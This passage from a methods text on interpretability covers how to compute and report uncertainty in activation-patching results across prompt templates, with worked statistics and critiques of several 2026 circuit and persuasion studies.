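which is almost four times as large. With five templates there are four degrees of freedom, so the interval uses the multiplier 2.78 instead of 1.96. It is 0.50 ± 0.19, or 0.31 to 0.69. The narrow interval would contain the true mean less than 40% of the time.

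Templates contribute 0.0045 of the total variance of 0.0047, so more prompts per template hardly help:

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.073 | ± 0.20 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 0.069 | ± 0.19 |
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 | 0.067 | ± 0.19 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.036 | ± 0.08 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.025 | ± 0.05 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.018 | ± 0.03 |

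Increasing the number of prompts from 200 to 2,000 while keeping the same five templates lowers the standard error by 0.002. Spreading the original 200 prompts over 20 templates nearly halves the standard error and takes no extra compute.

If each of the five templates has the same number of prompts, the researcher can calculate the standard error by averaging the results within each template, taking the SD of the five averages and dividing by √5. This already includes the prompt effects, so the researcher doesn't need to estimate the two SDs separately.

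If the claim covers only these five templates, the template effects are fixed rather than sampled, and the standard error is 0.20 / √200 = 0.014. For a claim about templates of this kind in general, the standard error is 0.069, and the usual 0.018 is wrong in both cases.

The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument about experiments with words in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). A researcher who compares reading times for a few dozen nouns and verbs wants to draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, but statistics that allow only for differences between readers support a conclusion only about the words tested. Clark's remedy was to treat the words as a random sample too. Evan Miller makes a similar recommendation for benchmarks in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), because several questions often share one reading passage. Miller reports that standard errors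 that allow for such clusters can be more than three times as large as those that don't.

The interval from 0.31 to 0.69 is for the average over all templates of this kind. A single new template can fall well outside it. The observed template means have an SD of √(0.15² + 0.20² / 40) = 0.153, so the 95% range for the mean of a sixth template with 40 prompts is

0.50 ± 2.78 × 0.153 × √(1 + 1/5) = 0.50 ± 0.47

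or 0.03 to 0.97. Someone who plans to use the cell on a new kind of sentence needs this range, and papers almost never report it.

Comparisons between cells can be much more precise than estimates of individual cells. A template that raises restoration at layer 12 will often raise it at layer 15 too, and this shared effect cancels out when the researcher subtracts one layer's restoration from the other's within each template. If the five differences have an SD of 0.05, their mean has an interval of ± 0.06, although the restoration at each cell is uncertain by ± 0.19. The researcher might therefore be able to show that patching layer 12 restores more than patching layer 15, but not that patching either one restores half of the gap.

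### Resampling whole templates

The bootstrap avoids formulas, and it also works for medians and ratios of sums. With templates, it goes as follows:

1. Fix the cell in advance, using other prompts.
2. Draw five templates at random from the five, with replacement. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Take all the prompts of each drawn template, and count them twice if the template was drawn twice.
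4. Recompute the summary at the cell.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times, and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the interval.

Resampling individual prompts instead would repeat the simple formula's error. Results that pair the same clean prompt with different corrupted prompts are also resampled together. The first step matters because resampling doesn't remove selection bias.

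The method works poorly with few templates. Five templates allow only 126 different resamples, and three allow ten. With five templates, resampling also understates the variance by a factor of (5 − 1) / 5, so the standard error in the example comes out at about 0.061 instead of 0.069. The percentile interval is also not widened to account for the small number of templates. Together, these errors make the interval about ± 0.12 instead of ± 0.19, so it would contain the true mean roughly 85% of the time instead of 95%. The usual formula for clustered standard errors also gives 0.061 unless the software applies a small-sample correction.

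With 20 templates, the bootstrap interval is only about 9% too narrow. With five templates, an interval calculated from the template means using the multiplier 2.78 is safer, though no method can correct for templates that the researcher didn't write.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates the overall mean, the SD between templates and the SD within them all at once. It is the better choice when templates have very different numbers of prompts, or when the data have more than one kind of grouping. If the same 40 landmarks fill the slots of all five templates, each restoration shares a template with 39 others and a landmark with four others. The model can include an effect for both:

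restoration = overall mean + template effect + landmark effect + remainder

The template bootstrap above would treat the landmarks as fixed, which is Clark's fallacy again with landmarks in place of words.

The model also gives more sensible estimates for small templates. Suppose one template has only four prompts, and they average 0.90 when the overall mean is 0.50. With the SDs of the example, the model moves this average towards the overall mean by giving it a weight of

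0.15² / (0.15² + 0.20² / 4) = 0.69

so the estimate for the template is 0.50 + 0.69 × 0.40 = 0.78. A template with 40 prompts would have a weight of 0.96 and barely move.

Mixed-effects models need as many templates as the other methods do. Five template means with an SD of 0.15 are compatible with a true SD anywhere from about 0.09 to 0.43. Software that uses the multiplier 1.96 regardless of the number of templates will report ± 0.13 in the example, so the researcher should use a small-sample correction such as Kenward–Roger. The standard model also assumes roughly normal effects, and a few restorations inflated by tiny gaps can badly violate that assumption.

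### How much circuits change with the data

Few patching papers report variation between templates, so the best evidence comes from work on circuits. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 resampled data sets for each model and task, extracted a circuit from each, and measured the overlap of every pair as in their comparison of sums and medians, discussed earlier. The overlap averaged 0.561 with resampled data, 0.799 with paraphrased prompts and 0.790 with newly generated data sets. They infer that individual edges vary with the sample, while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to rewording.

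The two main averages cover different tasks, because the paraphrasing test left out verb agreement:

| Task | Model | Overlap, resampled prompts | Overlap, paraphrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.74 |
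| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | not tested |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | not tested |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | not tested |

On the five combinations that have both values, the averages are 0.43 and 0.80, so the difference is even larger than the published one.

The difference between the overlaps is also suspiciously large. Two resampled data sets should differ from each other about as much as two new data sets of the same size, yet the overlaps are 0.561 and 0.790. Something else probably differed between the experiments, perhaps the number of prompts. The circuit errors also suggest this. On indirect objects, the Llama circuits from resampled data disagreed with the full model on 66–69% of prompts, while those from new or paraphrased data disagreed on only 15–22%. The comparison is therefore weak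 evidence that rewording matters less than resampling. Whatever the explanation, the low overlap under resampling is itself a problem.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a circuit should have a mean overlap above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples before researchers call it stable. They stress that the threshold is tentative. Two seven-edge circuits fail if they differ by a single edge, since 6 / 8 is 0.75, while two 20-edge circuits that share 18 edges pass, since 18 / 22 is about 0.82. Of the eight combinations in the table, only GPT-2 small on verb agreement passes, and its circuit had one edge in the earlier comparison.

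The threshold doesn't transfer directly to heat maps. Suppose a bright band covers layers 10 to 19 in one resample and layers 12 to 21 in another. The overlap is 8 / 12, or 0.67, even though the two curves may be nearly identical. Printing the share of resamples in which each cell reaches half the peak is more informative. Méloux and colleagues publish a similar count for 330 greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, extracted with many different settings. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and only seven appeared in more than 80% of them. The count shows which few edges don't depend on the settings.

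Part of the instability comes from the approximate scores. Wu and colleagues replaced EAP-IG with CEAP, which weights each gradient by how far the activation actually moves at that step. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and treated each template separately. Circuits from CEAP overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more. Real activation patching doesn't have this approximation error, so maps based on it should be more stable than these circuits.

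### Templates with different circuits

Wu and colleagues also extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. Their result on verb agreement looks like the opposite of the 0.799 above. In GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them.

Both results can be true because the two studies measured different things. Méloux and colleagues averaged edge scores over a whole data set and compared the resulting circuits. If half of every data set comes from template A and half from template B, the circuits can be almost identical across data sets even if the two templates share no edges, because each average contains the same mixture. Comparing single prompts would reveal the difference between the templates. The tasks don't match either, since verb agreement is the one task that Méloux and colleagues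 didn't paraphrase.

The templates also differ in where they place the noun that decides the next verb. Wu and colleagues used 15 sentence frames, each in a singular and a plural version. In "The teachers the parent", the deciding noun is the last word. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", it is the second word, and the model has to carry its number to the end of the prompt. The deciding noun comes last in 12 of the 30 templates, and in those the clean and corrupted prompts differ only at the final position. This difference may be what separates the two groups. If so, the groups reflect two different problems with the same grammatical name, and a patching map with token roles would show the difference directly.

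A test suggests that the circuits aren't interchangeable, though it covers only this pair of prompts. The two circuits have 754 and 712 edges and share 164. On the prompt about teachers, the full model favoured the correct verb forms by 0.12 in probability, and the prompt's own circuit favoured them by 0.07. With the circuit from the prompt about senators, the score was −0.22. Wu and colleagues interpret this as the circuit pushing the model in the wrong direction. But a circuit that did nothing would give the score of the corrupted prompt, which should itself be negative because that prompt calls for the other verb form. Without that score, the result could equally mean that the borrowed circuit restored nothing.

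Differences between templates aren't always this large. In a Python task about closing quotation marks, prompts from different templates had an average overlap of 0.37 in an ordinary dense model. Wu and colleagues also tested models trained to have few non-zero weights, hoping this would make all templates use the same circuit, but found little evidence that it did.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) show in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* that the relevant grouping depends on the model. Their method, ACC++, traces which earlier components caused each attention head to attend where it did, using a single run of the model and no patching. They applied it to indirect-object prompts with two name orders and 15 wordings. In the earlier sentence about John and Mary, the answer is the second name, and swapping the first two names makes the answer the first name.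 In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters by name order, with no clear effect of wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording.

A researcher who separated prompts by name order would therefore have the right groups for GPT-2 small and the wrong ones for Pythia. Even the right groups may look alike on a heat map. One head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small moves the answer to the output with either name order, so patching its output could give a bright cell in both groups. Franco and colleagues found that the head receives different signals in the two cases. When the answer comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". The signals when the answer comes first were labelled as more general cues about parallel structure. These automatic labels are only suggestive, but the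 difference between the signals doesn't depend on them.

### Different circuits with the same function

Low overlap doesn't prove that a model uses different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) held the task fixed and varied how common the tokens were. They gave five Pythia models a sequence of unrelated words followed by the start of the same sequence, and the models had to copy the next word. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture. Repeating each of these five conditions three times per model produced 75 circuits.

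Circuits from the same band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, the average overlap was 0.38 within a band and 0.37 between bands, so the low overlap between bands was not enough to show that the circuits were specialised. The difference between the two averages was statistically reliable in all five models, but it ranged only from 0.013 to 0.032.

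Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested what the edges did by starting from the core of edges shared by all five conditions and adding the edges selected in only one band. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others. If the added edges had performed a computation specific to rare or common words, the second gain should have been much smaller. In the four larger models, edges shared by at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the core and the full circuit. Redundancy probably explains this. When several edges can do the same job, the search keeps one, and which one depends on small differences in the data. The same tests did detect a difference in small models trained to use two separate rules, so they can find real specialisation.

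The circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on common words, but those from the two more common bands reached only 72% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. They varied word frequency but kept the prompt structure fixed, so their result is compatible with differences between sentence frames, as they note when discussing the name-order clusters. The result does mean that low overlap between two templates needs a transfer test before it counts as evidence of two mechanisms.

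With activation patching, a researcher can easily test whether a result holds across two templates by choosing a cell on the first and measuring its restoration on the second. If layer 12 restores 0.6 on both, differences elsewhere in the map don't matter for a claim about layer 12. If it restores 0.6 on the first and 0.1 on the second, the templates differ, and redundancy in a search can't explain the difference because nothing was searched on the second template.

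A component can be stable across prompts without being specific to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for individual prompts on six tasks in five models. With EAP-IG, a median of 89% of the heads and MLP blocks in a prompt's circuit appeared in at least half of the task's circuits, compared with 4% for single neurons. Yet removing a task's own heads and MLP blocks reduced performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. The stable components were mostly ones that every task needs. A cell that stays bright in every template may be equally generic, and a map from an unrelated task would show whether it is.

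### A location that vanished with the prompt shell

A patching study of policy texts shows that a few prompts in one format can support only limited conclusions. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B multiple-choice questions about rules. One family of questions asked about a rule's force, such as whether it requires or merely permits something, and another asked who has authority. Yoo restored clean residual-stream states in 26 layers at five token roles and used the answer letters for the score. Each question appeared in two prompt shells, the standard text around a question. One shell was direct, and the other cast the model as an analyst. Each shell also had a version with the answer order swapped.

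A region passed if its mean restoration exceeded the 95th percentile of random regions by more than 0.05 and the lower end of its bootstrap interval exceeded their mean. The main results came from six validation pairs per family. The table shows questions about the force of a rule, all at the final prompt token:

| Shell and answer order | Layer | Mean restoration | 95% interval | Threshold | Result |
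|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, original | 7 | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.40 | 0.09 | pass |
| Direct, original | 8 | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.28 | 0.09 | pass |
| Direct, swapped | 7 | 0.26 | 0.10 to 0.46 | 0.16 | pass |
| Direct, swapped | 8 | 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.41 | 0.16 | pass |
| Direct, swapped | 10 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.36 | 0.16 | pass |
| Analyst, original | 12 | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.08 | 0.05 | fail |

No region passed with the analyst shell, and for questions about authority, none passed even with the direct shell. Yoo concludes that the patching results reflect a prompt-sensitive signal close to the answer, not a stable mechanism for handling policy.

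Even the results that pass are fragile. A bootstrap of six pairs has the same weakness as a bootstrap of five templates. A rough correction for the small sample widens the interval for layer 7 in the first row to about −0.07 to 0.46, which includes zero. The interval also does not account for the search over 130 regions, although the comparison with random regions offers some protection.

The list of passing layers raises another doubt, because the guaranteed cell (last layer, answer position) should pass in every shell. Either the "final prompt token" was not the answer position, or the patching didn't work as intended.

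Two shells are too few to estimate how much restoration varies between shells, since the 95% confidence interval for an average of two values extends 12.7 standard errors either side. They can still rule out the claim that these layers carry the information in every format, because that takes only one counterexample. If Yoo had used only the direct shell, adding more questions would have narrowed the intervals around layers 7 and 8 and made an unstable result look more reliable.

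### Pooling, separating or grouping templates

Before combining templates into one map, the researcher should look at their separate means. Take two studies with five templates of 40 prompts and a within-template SD of 0.20:

| | Template means at the chosen cell | Overall mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 0.52, 0.49, 0.55, 0.47, 0.51 | 0.51 | ± 0.04 |
| Study 2 | 0.66, 0.62, 0.58, 0.34, 0.30 | 0.50 | ± 0.21 |

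Pooling the templates is reasonable in study 1 because variation among prompts gives each template's mean a standard error of 0.20 / √40 = 0.03, which is enough to explain all the differences between the means. If the same cell is also the peak in every template, one averaged map with a template-level interval describes the data well.

In study 2, the overall mean of 0.50 describes none of the templates. The safe choice is to report a map, or at least a mean, for each template. This is also the right choice with only two or three templates, because the spread between templates is almost impossible to estimate from so few. Writers should name the templates their claim covers.

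The templates in Study 2 also seem to fall into two groups, one around 0.6 and one around 0.3. Splitting them is worthwhile if the researcher can state a rule that sorts the templates without using their maps, such as whether the deciding noun is the last word. Some rule will fit almost any five numbers after the fact, so the rule needs to be tested on new templates. Putting new words in the old templates would reproduce the same five template effects. The researcher first writes down the rule and which kind of template should have the higher value, then creates new templates of both kinds and patches the same cell in all of them.

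With four new templates in each group, there are 70 ways to divide the eight means into two sets of four. If all four means in the group predicted to be higher exceed all four in the other, the one-sided p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. With three templates in each group, the lowest possible p-value is 1/20, so even a perfect result would only just reach the 0.05 threshold. If the prediction holds, the paper should report a separate averaged map and interval for each group. If it fails, the templates still differ, and the paper should report them one by one.

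## Reporting the result and judging a published claim

The same maps can give a restoration of 0.50 with a wide interval or 0.81 with a narrow one, depending on which summary a paper reports. Readers can interpret the number only if the claim made about it matches the evidence and the paper states how the researchers computed it.

### Matching sentences to evidence

| Sentence | Evidence it needs | Not enough |
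|---|---|---|
| "On average this cell restores half the gap." | The mean at that cell, with an interval that allows for templates | The mean of the per-prompt peaks |
| "In most prompts this cell restores at least half the gap." | The median at that cell, or the share of prompts above 0.5, with an interval | A mean of 0.5 |
| "In each prompt some cell restores the gap." | The per-prompt peaks, including the lowest, and the same search with control patches | A high average peak |
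| "This cell carries the information across prompts." | A fixed cell tested on held-out prompts and templates, with a result for each template | A cell that wins in most bootstrap resamples |

*Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which studies how harmless rewording changes a model's answers, reports its patching results as counts. Patching recovered 43 of 60 samples in Llama-3 8B, 3 in Mistral 7B and none in Qwen2.5 7B. If the samples are independent, the 95% interval for Llama is 59% to 81%, which justifies saying "most". The Qwen result is compatible with a true share of up to about 6%, so it doesn't justify "never". Such a count describes a fixed cell only if the researchers patched the same cell in every sample.

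*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, recommends combining patching with held-out families of prompts, which matches the last row.

Verbs can also overstate a result. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 185 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. For 53.5% of the claims, readers could take the wording to mean more than the method can establish. Typically, researchers had shown by patching that a component affects the output, then called it "the circuit" or wrote that it "encodes" something. The percentage is uncertain because a language model did the main classification, and the figures ranged from 34% to 66% when seven models repeated it. The meaning of "encodes" isn't settled either, since the study's codebook treats it as one of the strongest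 claims while its checklist for authors lists it as only an association. "Restores" is safer because it describes what the researcher measured.

### What a report must state

Patching results depend on the set-up, as *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), a study of how models read code, also stresses. A reader who wants to check or repeat a combined map therefore needs the following:

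- How many prompts and templates the researchers wrote, used and excluded, with the reason for each exclusion.
- The output score and why they chose it.
- The gap rule: the smallest gap allowed, whether the researchers fixed it before patching, and whether they averaged ratios or divided one average by another.
- Whether they clipped restorations, and whether they did so before or after averaging.
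- How they aligned positions, and how they combined several tokens into one cell.
- Whether they averaged before taking the maximum or took a maximum in each prompt first.
- How many cells they searched, including layers or window sizes that they tried and dropped, and which guaranteed cells they left out.
- Whether they used signed or absolute effects, both for the averages and for finding peaks.

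According to the checklist attached to *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), authors should state which source of variation their error bars cover, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. They should also avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values. For example, an interval of ± 8 points around a share of 95% would extend to 103%.

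A paper should also state when the researchers decided to stop adding prompts. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives intervals for two situations. If restorations are clipped to the range from 0 to 1 and the number of prompts n is fixed in advance, a 95% interval has a half-width of at most

√(ln(2 / 0.05) / 2n)

which is 0.05 for 738 independent prompts. If the researcher may look at the result after every prompt and stop at any point, Asiaee's simplest interval has a half-width of 0.11 for the same 738 prompts. Methods that adapt to the observed variance need far fewer runs. But none of these intervals removes the bias from clipping or allows for prompts that share a template.

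### Which figures to show

Four kinds of figure cover most of what a reader needs:

1. The typical map, usually the mean, with the tested cell outlined and the guaranteed cells crossed out.
2. A map of the spread, such as the standard deviation between template means in each cell.
3. The number of prompts that peak in each cell, on the same axes.
4. A few individual maps, chosen by a stated rule.

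One workable rule is to sort the test prompts by their restoration at the tested cell and print the maps at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The reader then sees a prompt where the patch works poorly, even if it doesn't suit the paper's argument. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest guarding against hand-picked examples by using random or complete samples and reporting negative cases.

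All the restoration maps should share one colour scale, with zero in the middle so that negative effects remain visible. Many plotting programs instead stretch the colours of each map to fit its own range. Take two prompts with three cells each:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, restoration | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Prompt B, restoration | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Colour in either map after rescaling | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

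When each heat map is rescaled so that its highest cell gets the brightest colour, the maps for prompts A and B look identical, even though patching cell 1 recovers almost everything in A and almost nothing in B. Rescaling can also make noise look like a real effect, because a map of noise has a highest cell too.

Rescaling each prompt's map to its own maximum can make the picture misleading, and averaging the rescaled maps makes the means wrong too. If one prompt has 0.90 in cell 1 and zero in cell 2, and another has zero in cell 1 and 0.09 in cell 2, the true means are 0.45 and 0.045. After rescaling, both means are 0.5.

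*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses a single colour scale for a set of heat maps that compare attention heads, but gives each scatter plot of the heads' outputs its own scale. A head whose output barely varies can therefore fill its panel as completely as the most important one. The panels also include a clustering index, but it is a ratio of distances, so it doesn't show the size of the variation either.

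### A complete results paragraph

Suppose the earlier example of five templates with 40 prompts each were a real study. With the missing details invented, its results paragraph could read:

> We copied clean MLP outputs into corrupted runs, one cell at a time, and scored the logit difference between the two candidate answers. We divided each signed effect by that prompt's gap, without clipping, and then averaged. We matched positions by token role and searched 93 cells (24 layers at four roles, minus three cells that must be zero). On 60 prompts from three templates, the highest mean restoration was 0.57, at layer 9 and the last subject token. We tested this cell on five new templates, with 45 prompts written for each. We dropped 11 of the 225 prompts because their gap was below 1 logit, a threshold set before patching, and kept the first 40 remaining per template. Mean restoration was 0.50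 (95% interval 0.31 to 0.69, from the spread of the template means, which were 0.68, 0.60, 0.52, 0.40 and 0.30). The median was 0.51, and 104 of the 200 prompts (52%) exceeded 0.5. Control states from unrelated subjects restored 0.06 on average. When we searched all 93 cells in each test prompt, the highest restoration averaged 0.81 (range 0.38 to 1.06), compared with 0.21 for controls. The highest cell was at layer 9 and the last subject token in 58 prompts (29%). On average over templates of this kind, restoring this cell closes about one-third to two-thirds of the gap. We do not claim that it closes half the gap in most prompts.

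The final sentence is necessary because 52% is too close to half, given how much the templates differ.

If the researchers had reported only the per-prompt peaks, the paragraph might have shrunk to this:

> Restoring a single MLP output recovers 81% of the gap on average (200 prompts, standard error 1 percentage point), most often at layer 9.

These figures come from the same maps, and the arithmetic is correct. But most readers would conclude that restoring the layer 9 output recovers about 81% of the gap. The tested cell recovers 50%, and the peak is elsewhere in 71% of the prompts. The short version also omits that control patches reach 0.21 under the same search, and its standard error doesn't account for the templates. An accurate short version would be: "In the average prompt, the best of 93 MLP outputs restores 81% of the gap, but which output is best varies between prompts."

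### An effect "across all samples"

Sun and colleagues' study of persuasion is a good test case because it reports its methods in unusual detail but contains one sentence that its averages don't fully support. They gave four models multiple-choice questions, preceded by either a neutral sentence or an appeal for a particular wrong answer. They then took one attention head's output at the final token of the neutral run and copied it into the persuasive run. The score was the rise in the probability of the correct answer, averaged over prompt pairs and not divided by the gap.

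One or two heads per model stood out, such as L17H24 (head 24 in layer 17) in Llama. Sun and colleagues infer a shared mechanism with a few heads "whose effect persists across all samples". The table shows the strongest head in each model, with effects in percentage points:

| Model and head | Pairs (questions) | Mean rise (95% interval) | Next-strongest head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, L17H24 | 277 (64) | 47.3 (41.8 to 53.0) | 12.0 |
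| Gemma 3 12B, L29H11 | 142 (40) | 65.7 (51.7 to 79.4) | 12.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B, L18H19 | 483 (77) | 36.4 (32.3 to 40.8) | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, L24H31 | 373 (62) | 36.1 (28.5 to 44.3) | 28.4 |

The claim that particular heads matter on average is well supported. The search covered between 768 and 1,152 heads per model, but in the first three models the top head's lead over the next is far too large for selection bias to explain. The intervals keep all the appeals for a question together. The same heads came first when the whole search was repeated with the wrong answer's name replaced by a description, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus. In Qwen, the two leading heads were almost tied. The second search used the same pool of 131 questions, so it tests new wording but not new questions.

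The evidence for a small set of heads is weaker in the second task, where a model picks the best of four web documents, one of which contains an instruction to choose it. In Gemma, a different head, L28H6, had the largest effect (32.6 points, against 27.6 for L29H11). In Qwen, the effects of the ten strongest heads ranged only from 7.7 to 14.4 points. Patching Qwen's two selected heads together raised the probability by 47.6 points, about twice the sum of their separate effects, so the single-head values predict the pair's effect poorly.

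"All samples" also means only the pairs that Sun and colleagues kept, in which the appeal moved the model to the intended wrong answer and both answers led by at least 10 percentage points. For Llama, that left 277 of 1,179 candidate pairs. This filter makes sense for studying successful persuasion, but the result doesn't cover appeals that the model resisted.

The paper doesn't report the median or distribution of the individual restoration effects for these pairs, or the share of pairs with a positive effect. Because a probability can't rise by more than 100 points, a mean rise of 47.3 points guarantees only that the effect was positive in at least 47.3% of the pairs, and the patch could have done nothing in the rest.

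The published intervals allow a better guess at how often the head helps. In logits, Llama's mean effect is 3.09, with an interval of 2.69 to 3.48 over 64 questions. If each question had the same number of appeals, the question averages would have a standard deviation of about 1.6, so zero would be almost two standard deviations below the mean. If those averages were also normally distributed, about 97% of them would be positive. The same calculation gives 94% to 99% for the other three models. The head probably helps on nearly all questions, but this is a rough reconstruction, and it doesn't measure differences between appeals for the same question.

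The paper does contain evidence about individual samples, but on other questions. Plots of the heads' outputs show individual points moving from one answer's cluster to another's when persuasion succeeds. This shows that the output changes along with the answer, but not that restoring the original output brings back the correct answer. In a steering experiment, the researchers changed which option the heads attended to. At the strength they tabulate for the multiple-choice questions, the share of answers that switched to the chosen option ranged from 41% in Llama to 86% in Qwen.

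The closest evidence comes from BBQ, a benchmark in which extra context resolves an ambiguous question. Sun and colleagues copied each head's output from the run with the extra context into the run without it, using 500 pairs per model, and counted how often the answer changed to the correct one. The answer changed to the correct one in 44.6% of pairs for Llama's head, 47.4% for Gemma's, 40.4% for OLMo's, and 6.0% and 1.4% for Qwen's two. A patch can also move the score without changing the answer. Patching L24H29 in Qwen moved the score 11.3 logits towards the correct answer on average, but the model had started 22.8 logits away.

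The phrase "across all samples" is therefore unsupported if it means that restoring the head helps in every pair. On BBQ, the heads usually failed to change the answer. This sentence would match the evidence: "Restoring L17H24 raised the probability of the correct answer by 47 percentage points on average, over 277 pairs from 64 questions in which persuasion had succeeded." A histogram of those 277 effects would show how close the original claim is to the truth, and the researchers could plot it without a new experiment if they saved the individual values.
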